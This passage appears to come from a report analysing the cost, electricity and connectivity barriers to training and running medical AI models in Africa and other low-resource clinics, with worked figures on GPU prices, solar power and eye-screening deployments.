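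The categories also suit large language models better than medical models. The OECD lists the RTX 3080 Ti, a gaming GPU, as able to adapt and run models but not to train them. Yet Selvan and colleagues trained nnU-Net from scratch on a similar card, the RTX 3090. A hospital in the Compute Desert could do the same if it could get one.

Some African universities and research centres have larger machines. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025) presents the Africa Compute Tracker, an online map of the continent's most powerful computers, and cites a count of up to 35 supercomputers in 11 countries, most of which rely on ordinary processors. Senegal's Taouey has 48 V100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and the machine in Côte d'Ivoire has 24 K80s, an older model.

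Manouan and colleagues compare these computers with a single Nvidia server containing eight H100s, which has a rated speed about 60 times Taouey's. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Nvidia rates the server using 8-bit numbers, whereas supercomputer ratings normally use much more precise ones. Old GPUs do hinder work with language models, because some of the software that makes those models efficient does not run on them. But Taouey's 48 GPUs would be more than enough for outlining tumours. Barakat and colleagues needed only one GPU to train on African brain scans.

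### Buying a GPU

GPUs cost roughly the same everywhere, so they are harder to afford where incomes are low. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of GDP per head in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. It does not specify the GPU, but Kenya's GDP per head is about $2,000, so the price must be around $1,500, which would buy a good gaming card. In the United States, the same card would cost less than 2% of GDP per head. Nvidia's most powerful chips sell for as much as $40,000, about 20 times Kenya's GDP per head.

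These ratios describe an average person, but the buyer is usually an institution. A large Kenyan hospital can afford a $1,500 card, but it pays the world price from a budget that depends on local incomes and must also cover medicines and salaries. Import taxes can raise the price further, as GSMA reports for Ethiopia.

#### The electricity bill and the hardware bill

Electricity is a small part of what a hospital would have to spend. For the nnU-Net brain model, it would cost $13 at 20 US cents per kWh. Nvidia launched the RTX 3090 GPU at $1,499 in 2020, and a complete workstation might cost about $3,000. At the brain model's average power draw of 180 watts, the computer would have to run non-stop for nearly five years before the electricity cost as much as the GPU alone.

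Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost a total of $490 million. It assumed electricity prices of 8 to 20 cents per kWh, which puts the power bill for 310 GWh at $25 million to $62 million. Most of the rest is the value the GPUs lost during the run.

That method counts only part of the hardware's life toward Grok 4's cost, because xAI can reuse the GPUs. A fair comparison would treat the hospital's workstation the same way, so the table's second row spreads the workstation's $3,000 cost over five years of constant use.

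| Job | Electricity | Hardware | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain model, on a computer bought for that job alone | $13 | $3,000 | 0.4% |
| Brain model, on a computer busy for five years | $13 | $25 | 34% |
| Grok 4 | $25–62 million | $428–465 million | 5–13% |

The brain model needs only about $25 worth of computer time, but a hospital can't buy a workstation for just a fortnight. If it trains one model and then leaves the machine mostly idle, it still pays the full $3,000. Sharing the machine with other hospitals could greatly reduce its costs, whereas cheaper electricity would make little difference.

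A carbon tax of $100 a tonne would add only about $3 to the hospital's cost for the brain job at the world's average carbon intensity. The hospital's limit is the purchase price of the hardware, at least where it has reliable power.

### Renting from abroad

Renting a GPU avoids the cost of buying one. Manouan and colleagues report that renting an H100 with a reservation cost a little over $2.20 an hour in September 2025. At that price, the 368 hours for the brain model would cost about $810, though a faster GPU might finish sooner. Barakat and colleagues' five-day run on 55 African cases would cost $264, and their six-hour run would cost $13.

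People in poorer countries who can afford cloud computing may still struggle to pay for it, because cloud companies generally require an international bank card. Manouan and colleagues cite World Bank data from 2021 in which only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Many more use mobile money, which lets them send and receive payments by phone without a bank account, but few cloud companies accept it. ST Digital, which operates in several African countries, is one that does. The card requirement probably affects students and small firms most, since a university or large hospital can usually pay through its bank.

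Cloud companies set most prices in US dollars. If a currency loses half its value against the dollar, the local price of a GPU-hour doubles, while a hospital's budget in local money stays the same. Manouan and colleagues describe repeated devaluations in Nigeria and Ghana and more severe currency problems in Zimbabwe and Sudan. GSMA reports that limits on buying foreign currency in Ethiopia restrict access to cloud services even for customers who can afford them.

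#### Distance and the law

Manouan and colleagues cite measurements showing that a signal typically takes 74 to 84 milliseconds to travel from Africa to an Amazon or Microsoft data centre and back, compared with 12 to 15 milliseconds from Europe and North America. The delay in reaching a distant data centre matters for a live conversation with a speech program, but makes no practical difference to a training run that lasts five days.

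Slow file transfers are a bigger problem for training. Satariano and Mozur describe Qhala, a Kenyan company that is building a language model for African languages on rented computers outside the continent. Its staff do much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster.

Privacy law can prevent hospitals from using computers abroad. Manouan and colleagues note that some African countries require organisations to store or process certain data within their borders. If such a rule covers patient scans and no local company rents out GPUs, a hospital has to buy its own or train models on data from elsewhere. Abolishing the rule would weaken patients' protection against misuse of their records abroad.

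American export controls have mattered more to companies building data centres than to hospitals buying one or two graphics cards. Manouan and colleagues describe a US scheme that sorted countries into tiers and limited sales of advanced chips to most of Africa. Satariano and Mozur report that Kenya was not on the list of countries with open access. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would drop the tiers, so the scheme is poor evidence of what African buyers face now.

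### The claim that only 5% have enough computing

Manouan and colleagues also repeat the statistic that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs. They attribute it to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), but it comes from a guest post on UNDP's website, *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024).

Tsado and Lee analysed the computing used by 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, a website that runs machine learning competitions. About 1% had GPUs at work. Another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, usually with donated credits or investors' money, and most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used laptops without GPUs or Google Colab, a service that offers some free GPU time.

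People who enter competitions on one website may differ from Africa's other AI developers. Many may be students, who are less likely to have a GPU at work, while researchers at well-equipped laboratories may not enter. The analysis also records what people used, not what they needed, and somebody who predicts crop prices from a spreadsheet can work well on a laptop.

Both writers have a stake in the result. Lee founded Zindi, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which has worked on ways to make African GPU clusters less risky for donors. In their post, they ask for a $15 million investment in such clusters.

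#### Checking the prices

Tsado and Lee write that $1,000 a month pays for about two hours a day on an A100, which works out to roughly $17 an hour. At $2.20 an hour, the same money would rent a newer and faster H100 for about 15 hours a day. Prices may have fallen in the ten months between the two figures, but a nearly eightfold drop is unlikely.

The post's second example is $5,000 a month for five hours a day, or about $33 an hour. Amazon charged about that much at the time for a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so the example may describe the whole machine. If so, each GPU cost around $4 an hour, and the startup had eight times as much computing power as the post suggests.

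The number of GPUs each startup uses also affects whether buying is cheaper than renting. By one estimate, $1 million spent on hardware in Africa could give 15 startups ten hours of computing a day for five years. With one GPU per startup, that is about 274,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $600,000 to rent at $2.20 per GPU-hour, less than buying. With eight GPUs each, renting would cost $4.8 million, and buying would be much cheaper.

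The 5% figure is therefore unreliable as an estimate for the continent. Still, the free service, which Manouan and colleagues describe as a couple of hours a week on an older GPU, is too limited for some medical work. At two hours a week, the 368-hour brain job would take three and a half years, even if the free GPU were as fast as an RTX 3090. Adapting an existing model to 100 chest X-rays, as Williams and colleagues did, is a much smaller job and would probably fit within the weekly limit.

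### What it means for patients

If hospitals in a country cannot train or adapt models, they have to rely on models trained on scans of other populations. The people scanned may have had different diseases, or the same disease at an earlier stage, and the scans may have come from different machines. A model can therefore be less accurate for the hospitals' own patients, with nothing in its output to show this.

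The tumour-outlining model at Yale was less accurate on the hospital's own scans than on contest scans, with an average Dice score of 0.81 compared with 0.90. If the model's outline and the expert's are the same size, a score of 0.90 means that 10% of the model's outline lies outside the expert's. At 0.81, 19% lies outside, so a radiologist has nearly twice as much to correct.

Yale is a wealthy American hospital, and some of its scans were blurred, so the result does not isolate the effect of a different population. The loss could be larger with the lower-resolution scans common in sub-Saharan Africa.

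An error of the same size could also do more harm there, because poorer health systems have fewer radiologists to notice and correct it.

Training on local scans is the obvious remedy, and the computing need not cost much. At rental prices, Barakat and colleagues' longer run costs $264, probably less than labelling the scans. At an hour per patient, tracing 55 tumours takes 55 hours of an expert's time, which costs about €2,000 at the hourly rate of about €37 implied by Fink and colleagues' figures for German radiologists. African salaries may be lower, but in a country with few radiologists the work also takes 55 hours away from patient care.

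Satariano and Mozur report that the most widely used AI systems work better in English and Chinese than in other languages, so a chatbot may give worse answers to a patient who describes symptoms in Wolof. African developers have started to address this by adapting free models, as Sunbird AI has done in Uganda. When the Senegalese group GalsenAI built a program that reads Wolof text aloud, a startup called Caytu provided the computing power.

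### New computing capacity in Africa

Cassava Technologies runs the largest effort to rent out GPUs within Africa. The effort began in South Africa, and Cassava's *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* lists Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco as the next countries. In September 2026, Cassava and Vodafone opened a centre in Egypt that rents GPUs to businesses and government bodies (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*).

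Manouan and colleagues put the cost of the original plan at about $720 million for up to 12,000 GPUs. That is about $60,000 per GPU, well above the price of even the most expensive chips, because the GPUs also need servers, networks, buildings and cooling.

Cassava now hopes to have 40,000 GPUs by 2030. Bannier reports in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (2026) that the company's Cape Town centre has more than 2,000, and that 40,000 would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Running all 40,000 continuously for a year would provide 350 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final training run alone used 246 million.

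Manouan and colleagues report that a UNDP-led coalition documented demand in Africa for seven million GPU-hours to train AI models. The Allen Institute used more than that to develop Olmo 3, but medical models need far less. Cape Town's 2,000 GPUs could supply 17.5 million GPU-hours in a year, enough in theory to meet all the documented demand.

Yet customers filled Cassava's centres sooner than the company expected. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Cape Town centre is already at full capacity and that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI data centres. Either the documented demand understated actual demand, or customers use most of the GPUs for work other than training. In 2025, Cassava expected its first five centres to meet only 10% to 20% of the region's demand.

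#### Local computing and emissions

Moving computing to Africa can make it easier to access but increase its carbon emissions. The University of Cape Town plans to run a shared AI computing facility for African universities and to install solar panels that generate 220 to 240 MWh a year. It expects the panels to avoid about 200 tonnes of emissions, which implies that the South African grid emits around 870 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh.

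At that carbon intensity, training the brain model would emit about 58 kilograms, the same as in Estonia. On the French supercomputer that trained BLOOM, it would emit less than 4 kilograms. This difference is small beside the benefit of a model that suits local patients, but the same gap in carbon intensity would matter for a data centre that used 100 megawatts. Such a data centre would emit less in Kenya, where most electricity comes from renewable sources.

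#### Donated computing

Charities and UN agencies also provide computing to people who cannot afford it. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced that several of its grantees in eight African countries would get access to Cassava's computers. UNDP's *Africa’s AI Moment* (2025) describes a plan for small GPU centres called timbuktoo AI Compute Nodes, which startups and universities could use instead of foreign cloud services. The nodes would run on renewable energy when available.

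UNDP expects the centres to save up to $600,000 a year. At $2.20 an hour, that would pay for about 273,000 GPU-hours, the output of 31 GPUs running all year. The saving is plausible if the centres together have at least 31 GPUs and keep them busy. UNDP does not say how many it will install, and it has announced plans but no results. It also intends to train local technicians, because foreign workers now do most of the work of installing data centres in Africa.

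Many donors prefer to give cloud credits, which let people use a company's computers free up to a certain value. Credits are quick to give, and donors do not have to ship or maintain anything. Tsado and Lee, who prefer local hardware, object that African users often have to wait until Americans have finished with the newer GPUs, that active researchers can use up their credits within months, and that nobody locally learns to run the machines. These drawbacks may not matter much to a hospital that wants to adapt a model once. A credit of a few hundred dollars would cover the computing and avoid the need for a credit card, although the hospital would still need permission to send its scans abroad.

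### Skills and procurement

Korir, Mwangi and colleagues argue in *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* that chips get too much attention and that a lack of hardware is only one of several connected problems. They surveyed African research institutions for the Science for Africa Foundation in March and April 2026. They received 118 submissions from 28 countries and kept the 67 that were complete and consistent enough to use. Most respondents said they worked on health or climate.

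Each institution rated itself from 0 to 3 on questions about computers, GPUs, software, data storage, internet connections, power, management and funding. Korir and colleagues combined the answers into a readiness score, giving the most weight to ordinary processors and GPUs. The average was 1.20 out of 3, or 40.1%. The scale ranks stages of development, not quantities, so this score does not mean that African institutions have 40% of the computing they need.

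The scores also reveal less about differences between countries than they seem to. With so few replies from each country, Korir and colleagues pulled national averages towards the continental one:

adjusted score = (replies × country's average + 5 × 1.20) ÷ (replies + 5)

A country with one reply and a perfect score of 3 would get (3 + 6) ÷ 6 = 1.5, or 50%. This adjustment is a sensible precaution against reading too much into one reply, but it also helps explain why all the published country scores lie between about 35% and 50%.

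Korir and colleagues found that many institutions lack people who can manage a group of GPUs or keep the software working. Some computers are available to only one department, and some users have nobody to ask for help. They conclude that institutions benefit much less from buying more hardware when they lack software skills. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it by comparing what institutions achieved after buying equipment. GPUs and ordinary processors were also among the lowest-scoring areas, so the answers do not show that skills are scarcer than hardware.

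Korir and colleagues report that an institution may have to hold a public tender, get guarantees from the supplier and clear the equipment through customs. By the time it finishes, the quoted price may have expired, the grant may have run out or the manufacturer may have replaced the model. They suggest that institutions agree on standard specifications and lists of approved suppliers and place orders together. A hospital that needs one desktop GPU can probably avoid most of these procurement steps, unlike a university that wants a cluster.

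Cassava's data centres are full, so enough customers evidently had the money and ability to use more than 2,000 GPUs. This is evidence against the idea that Africa mainly lacks skilled users. But those customers chose to pay for computing, whereas a university that receives a donated cluster may have no staff to run it. The main shortage can differ even within a city, where an established AI company may lack chips while a hospital lacks skills.

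A shortage of chips can also cause a shortage of skilled people. Nicolás Wolovick, who runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing centres from a converted university room, told the New York Times that top students regularly leave for the United States or Europe, where they can get GPUs. Training more people will not help his university much if the best keep leaving.

Korir and colleagues recommend that, before any equipment arrives, each site name the people who will run the equipment and show how the site will pay the continuing costs. They would judge a project by how many people regularly use the computers and what research they complete, rather than by the number of GPUs installed. Records of this use and research would also let donors check whether paying for a technician achieves more than buying another GPU.

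## Electricity and internet connections in clinics

A clinic with the money and staff for a deep learning model still needs electricity to run it. The camera or scanner and the device that analyses the image both have to work while the patient is there. If the model runs on a company's servers, the clinic also needs a working internet connection during the visit.

### How many clinics lack reliable power

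About 433 million people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries rely on health facilities with no electricity, and another 478 million rely on facilities with an unreliable supply, according to Vinci, Kwong and colleagues (2026) in *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings*. The numbers come from *Energizing health* (2023), which the World Health Organization wrote with the World Bank and two energy organisations.

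The WHO team estimated the number of these people indirectly, using national surveys of health facilities in 27 countries, carried out between 2015 and 2022. If 15% of a country's facilities had no electricity, the team assumed that 15% of its people relied on such facilities. For countries without a survey, it used the regional average. Hospitals usually treat more people than rural clinics and tend to have better power, so this method may overestimate the number. But the estimate covers only about three-quarters of the people in these countries, and WHO thinks the true total is probably higher.

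The surveys are also getting old. In eight African countries where researchers repeated a simpler survey, about 3% more facilities had electricity each year, so a figure from 2015 could be well out of date.

WHO estimated that of about 167,000 health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa, 25,000 had no electricity and another 68,000 had an unreliable supply, or 56% in total. In Senegal, 53% of urban facilities reported reliable power, compared with 3% of rural ones.

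Many facilities have no working backup either. In six countries with national data, the share of facilities with a working, fuelled generator ranged from 7% to 53%. Solar panels don't need fuel, but they still need maintenance. In Burkina Faso, where most electrified facilities rely on solar power, about 30% of the systems stop working within three to five years.

The World Bank has estimated that it would cost $4.9 billion to connect every health facility without electricity, and provide backup for those with an unreliable supply, in 63 low- and middle-income countries. Severi (2026), in *Towards a renewed commitment to energy for healthcare*, calculates that this is about $5 for each person affected. The total is ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4.

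Vinci and colleagues put yearly maintenance of a solar system at 3% to 5% of the equipment's price, and a new set of batteries, needed every five to seven years, at up to 35%. Donors often pay for the equipment but leave the health ministry or the clinic to pay for maintenance and new batteries.

### What sensors recorded

Sensors plugged into the mains measure electricity supply more exactly than surveys, which depend on what staff remember. Vinci and colleagues bring together sensor readings from three countries.

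| | Nigeria | DR Congo | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 93 | 25 | 210 |
| Length of monitoring | 18 months | 29 months | 18 months |
| Voltage within 10% of the standard | 27% | 74% | 87% |
| Outages per day | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Median length of an outage | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

These figures are not national averages. The Congolese facilities are all in North Kivu, a province with a long-running armed conflict, and the Nigerian and Kenyan readings come from a report published in 2019. The medians also don't reflect some long outages. In North Kivu, a quarter of outages lasted more than 81 minutes.

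Surveys of clinic electricity can miss short outages that would shut down a computer. Surveyors commonly ask whether the power failed for more than two hours on any day in the past week. A Nigerian clinic with two six-minute outages a day would count as having reliable electricity, but a desktop computer without a battery would switch off twice a day. The figure of 478 million may therefore leave out many people whose clinics could not keep a computer running.

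Laptop chargers and many desktop power supplies accept anything from 100 to 240 volts, so they may keep working when the voltage (the electrical pressure that pushes current through a device) is low, but a surge can destroy them. WHO cites data from 33 hospitals in ten low-income countries, where power problems caused nearly a third of equipment failures. Donated GPUs face this risk too, since Vinci and colleagues report that only 10% to 30% of medical equipment donated in sub-Saharan Africa is ever used, partly because it does not suit local conditions.

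Internet connections are harder to assess. Vinci and colleagues do not estimate how many clinics have one, though they suggest that facilities record how much of the time it works. Power cuts also interrupt the connection when they switch off the router.

### A clinic's power budget

A primary clinic, which handles vaccinations, births and everyday illness, may need less than 20 kWh a day, according to Vinci and colleagues. A large referral hospital may need several hundred. The table shows what 20 kWh could power. Most of the power ratings come from WHO, mainly from the upper end of its ranges, and the hours of use are illustrative.

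| Device | Power | Use per day | Energy per day | Share of 20 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, charging | 6 W | 3 hours | 0.02 kWh | 0.1% |
| Laptop | 60 W | 8 hours | 0.5 kWh | 2% |
| Wi-Fi router | 10 W (assumed) | 24 hours | 0.2 kWh | 1% |
| Portable X-ray unit | 300 W | 2 hours | 0.6 kWh | 3% |
| Ten LED lamps | 150 W | 12 hours | 1.8 kWh | 9% |
| Vaccine refrigerator | 100 W | 24 hours | 2.4 kWh | 12% |
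| Steam steriliser | 3,500 W | 1 hour | 3.5 kWh | 18% |
| Oxygen concentrator | 350 W | 24 hours | 8.4 kWh | 42% |
| GPU workstation, waiting | 100 W (assumed) | 24 hours | 2.4 kWh | 12% |
| GPU workstation, training | 180 W | 24 hours | 4.3 kWh | 22% |

Everything except the workstation adds up to about 17.4 kWh. An idle workstation brings the total to 19.8 kWh, and one training a model brings it to 21.8 kWh, which is over the limit. The 180 watts used for training is the average from Selvan and colleagues' estimate for the brain-tumour model. The 100 watts assumed for an idle workstation is consistent with the hospital workstations described earlier, which each used about 2.3 kWh a day while idle.

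A clinic without a cable or a mobile signal would need a satellite link. According to WHO, one draws 22 to 300 watts, or 0.5 to 7.2 kWh over a full day. At the upper end, the link would use more electricity than the workstation, so a clinic that chose cloud computing to save power could use more of it.

A phone uses very little electricity to check retinal photos. In Doshi and Shah (2026), *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a small model took about 25 milliseconds to check a photo on an ordinary processor. If a phone took ten times as long and drew 6 watts, checking both eyes of 100 patients would use about 0.08 watt-hours. The workstation uses nearly 30,000 times as much when left idle for a day.

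#### The price of solar electricity

Clinics far from the grid often make their own electricity. Vinci and colleagues report that solar systems with 5 kilowatts of panels and a 12 kWh battery recently cost $10,000 to $19,000 at primary clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, plus $400 to $500 a year for maintenance.

If such a system delivered 20 kWh a day for ten years and needed one new set of batteries, its electricity would cost roughly 24 to 42 cents per kWh. The 66.1 kWh for the brain model would cost between $16 and $28, so training would still be cheap if the clinic had electricity to spare. But at night the workstation would run on the battery, and 14 hours of training would use about a fifth of the battery's charge, which the clinic would need for lights and the refrigerator.

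### Training through power cuts

The brain model took 368 hours to train, or just over 15 days. At Nigeria's rate of 2.05 outages a day, the power would fail about 31 times during training. It would fail 20 times at Kenya's rate and 10 times at North Kivu's.

If the software had to start over after every outage, it would be very unlikely to finish the job. The job is five separate training runs of about 74 hours each, and the Nigerian clinics went less than 12 hours between outages on average. If outages came at random, each run would have about a 0.2% chance of avoiding one.

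Developers can avoid starting again by saving the weights at regular intervals. Hourly saves would limit the loss to half an hour of work per outage on average, or about 16 hours over the whole job. Somebody would also have to restart the computer, or set it up to restart by itself. If the power failed on a Friday evening and nobody came in until Monday, one short outage could delay the job by more than those 16 hours.

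An uninterruptible power supply, a battery that takes over the moment the mains fails, would solve most of this. A workstation drawing 180 watts needs only 18 watt-hours to run through a six-minute outage and about 240 watt-hours for an 81-minute one. The longer outage requires a larger battery, but 240 watt-hours is still much less than the solar system's 12 kWh.

A clinic with a suitable battery could probably train the model, but this would use a fifth of its electricity for two weeks. A university or city hospital with a better power supply could train the model once for many clinics, which could then download it or receive it on a memory stick.

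The same outages hardly affect inference, which usually takes seconds. If the power fails while a model is analysing a scan, a nurse can repeat the analysis. A phone or laptop would keep running on its battery.

### Running a model in the clinic or in the cloud

A clinic that only wants to use a finished model can run it on its own device or send images to a company's servers.

| What the clinic needs | Cloud | Phone or laptop | GPU workstation |
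|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | any connected device | a phone or laptop | a computer costing about $3,000 |
| Electricity | for the device and the connection | for the device | 2.4 kWh a day or more |
| Internet | for every patient | for updates only | for updates only |
| Size of model | any | small | medium to large |
| Permission to send images elsewhere | yes | no | no |

Companies have often run their models in the cloud, where they can use a large model and update it in one place. Several well-known eye-screening programs work this way, as *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* notes, and poor internet access limits their use in poorer countries. These programs look for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Offline versions have existed for years. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Community-Based Diabetic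 Retinopathy Screening* (2019) tested one that ran on a smartphone attached to a retinal camera.

#### Sending only some of the images

Doshi and Shah tried combining the two approaches. A small model on the clinic's computer first decides from a photo whether a patient may need to see a specialist. If so, the computer sends the photo to a much larger model in the cloud, which grades how serious the damage is. They tested this on 733 photos from a public collection, 298 of which showed enough damage for a referral.

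The small model missed 3 of the 298, while the large model, working alone, missed 12. That doesn't make the small model better, because Doshi and Shah had set it to refer patients whenever there was much doubt. It wrongly flagged 68 healthy or mildly affected eyes, about twice as many as the large model. When they let the large model overrule the small one, false alarms fell by half, but missed cases rose from 3 to 15.

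The clinic would have to send only half of the photos. The amount of data fell by less, 35%, because photos of damaged eyes had larger files on average. The saving also depends on how many patients are ill. Doshi and Shah give a formula:

share sent = sensitivity × share with disease + (1 − specificity) × share without disease

The small model flags 99.0% of diseased eyes (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 84.4% of other eyes unflagged (its specificity). In the test collection, 41% of photos showed disease that needed a referral, compared with 22.5% of eyes in a Zambian screening programme described below. If the model worked equally well in that programme, the clinic would send about 34% of its photos.

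The combined method saves little money on mobile data. Sending all the photos would take 2.3 gigabytes per 1,000, and the combined method saves 0.8 gigabytes of that, or about $1.60 at $2 per gigabyte. A more important advantage is that the clinic can still decide whom to refer when the internet is down, and get the detailed grades later.

These results come from stored photos, and Doshi and Shah measured the speed on a workstation's processor, not on the kind of device a clinic might have. They present the method as feasible but do not claim that it helps patients.

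### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Google researchers observed clinics in Thailand that used a cloud-based model to assess photographs of patients' eyes. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses took the photographs and sent them to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to respond. Google's model could return a result within ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

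For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses over eight months at 11 Thai clinics that used the system.

The model rejected more than a fifth of the eye photos as too poor to judge. Google had trained it on high-quality images, but the nurses often worked in badly lit rooms and screened dozens of patients an hour. With one photo per eye, about 20% to 36% of patients would have had at least one rejected, depending on how often both photos failed together.

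At first, the study's rules required every patient whose photo was rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses, especially when they could see no sign of disease in the photo. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the rules so that an eye specialist first reviewed the rejected photo and the patient's records. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip, but it took up the time of the specialists whose workload the system was meant to reduce.

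Each photo also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and the connection sometimes failed, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

That is 12 minutes per patient. Uploading two photos would take only two or three of those minutes. Failed connections and repeated photos probably account for some of the rest. With a model running in the clinic, the nurse would not have needed to upload photos and would have known immediately if one was too dark, but the lighting would still have been poor.

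*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that Google could have prevented these problems by studying how the clinics worked before introducing the system. This seems right for the lighting and the referral rules, which a visit would have revealed. Studying the clinics would not have made the internet connection faster, but it might have led Google to choose a model that worked offline.

The project continued despite the difficulties. A later trial, reported in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used a deep learning system at nine Thai primary care sites and gave results while patients were still there. Google has since reported that its model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

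Same-day results can make patients more likely to seek further care. ICEH's *Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy in LMICs*, a summary of research in poorer countries, describes a study in Rwanda in which more people went to the specialist eye clinic when they learned on the day of screening that they needed to. A clinic that has to wait until evening for a usable connection would lose that advantage.

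### The Zambian study

In *Artificial intelligence using deep learning to screen for referable and vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*, Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 76,370 retinal photos from Singapore and tested it on 4,504 from Zambia's Copperbelt province. The Zambian photos came from 1,574 people with diabetes who had visited a mobile screening unit in five towns and cities.

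The model flagged 92% of the eyes that needed a referral and correctly cleared 89% of the others. It detected over 99% of sight-threatening cases. This is encouraging for countries that cannot afford to train their own models, since a model can evidently remain useful in a population very different from the one it was trained on.

The study is much less informative about power and internet connections. The screening unit took the photos between February and June 2012, but the model adapts two network designs that researchers introduced in 2014 and 2015. Bellemo and colleagues must therefore have run the model on stored photos years later. None of those patients depended on its results, and a power cut in the Copperbelt could not have interrupted the analysis.

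Later writers have overstated the result. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* (Shahid, Nisha and colleagues, 2026) lists the tool as one "limited by connectivity". The original study did not measure cost or the quality of the telecommunications network in a working clinic, though Shahid and colleagues say it raised concerns about both. Cost and a poor network may well hold back such a tool in Zambia.

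ICEH found only three studies that looked at how to fit AI eye screening into ordinary services, and electricity and internet access were among the obstacles. *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* describes a programme in northern Tanzania that has gone further than the Zambian study by buying an AI system and introducing it into regular screening.

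Even a perfect connection would not fix a shortage of specialists. Seminara reports in *Using AI to Screen for Diabetic Retinopathy in Africa* that the Zambian team warned that poorer areas also need enough specialists to treat the people the model refers.

### What should get the power first

When a clinic cannot power everything, there is a strong case for putting oxygen, lights and refrigeration before computing. Vinci and colleagues recommend that clinics with too little electricity protect the supply to critical services, such as delivery rooms and surgery.

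The evidence for solar-powered oxygen is especially good. In Papua New Guinea, 38 remote health facilities received solar-powered oxygen concentrators, machines that extract oxygen from the air. Deaths fell from 2.83 to 1.17 per 100 pneumonia admissions. The programme also tried to improve care in other ways, so oxygen may not explain the whole fall. In a randomised trial in Uganda, solar-powered oxygen cost $27 for each year of healthy life saved, about half as much as oxygen from cylinders.

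A study in Ghana found that patients' risk of dying in a health facility was 43% higher for each day the power was out for more than two hours. This is a correlation, and facilities with frequent power cuts may have other problems that endanger patients.

Tadahal, Dwivedi and Athe (2026), in *Powering care at the frontlines*, interviewed 55 staff at rural clinics in Karnataka, India, that had received solar panels. They said that before the panels came, nurses delivered babies and treated snakebites by the light of their phones, and power cuts of two or three days ruined vaccine stocks.

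The interviews had no comparison group, and the SELCO Foundation, which helps install solar power in Indian clinics, was one of the two bodies that gave the study ethical approval. It is still plausible that nurses need light to deliver babies.

Whether a model competes with these needs depends on where it runs. The 66.1 kWh used to train the brain model would run a 350-watt oxygen concentrator for nearly eight days. A workstation left on all day uses the same amount of electricity as the concentrator does in seven hours. In a clinic short of power, either use would be hard to justify while a patient needed the concentrator.

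Checking 100 patients' eyes with a model on a phone uses as much electricity as an oxygen concentrator uses in about one second, so scarce power is no reason to keep such a model out of a clinic that can charge a phone. The case is less clear for a portable X-ray unit, which needs far more power than a phone, but only for short periods. A clinic might want the X-rays even without a model to read them.

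New solar panels may not end the competition for electricity for long. Severi reports that electricity use rose by 158% within a year at the first six hospitals in Sierra Leone that his organisation, Sustainable Energy for All, helped to equip. Staff find uses for power once it is available, so a system that seems more than large enough when it is installed can soon be too small.

A clinic that wants a workstation can put it on a separate circuit from the essential equipment, as the SELCO Foundation already does in India for less important devices. Staff can run long jobs around midday, when the solar panels may produce more than the clinic needs. The circuit can switch off before the battery runs low, so the oxygen concentrator and vaccine refrigerator would still have power through the night.

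## Making models cheaper to train and run

A clinic that cannot spare power for a workstation can still use a model that fits on a phone or laptop. Developers can reduce the energy used in training by starting from existing weights, though this doesn't make the finished model smaller. To shrink the model, they can round its weights, which saves none of the energy already used to train it.

### Starting from existing weights

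Transfer learning needs fewer training rounds and fewer labelled scans than training from scratch, because the model has already learned to detect edges, textures and shapes. Adapting the pathology model Prov-GigaPath used a small fraction of the electricity needed for its original training, but the adapted model still used about five times as much energy per slide as the equally accurate TransMIL. An adapted model can also retain errors from its original training.

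Developers still have to choose a model to start from, often by trying many. *MedicalRec* describes a program that uses results from 3,000 papers to suggest image models for a new medical task. At best, the right model was among its first 100 suggestions about three-quarters of the time. Few developers could afford to train 100 candidates, so the program doesn't yet remove much trial and error.

#### Training a few added weights

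Adjusting every weight takes far more memory than running the model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores the weight, a more precise copy, the latest correction and two running averages. A model with 4 billion weights therefore needs about 64 GB, more than the 24 GB on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

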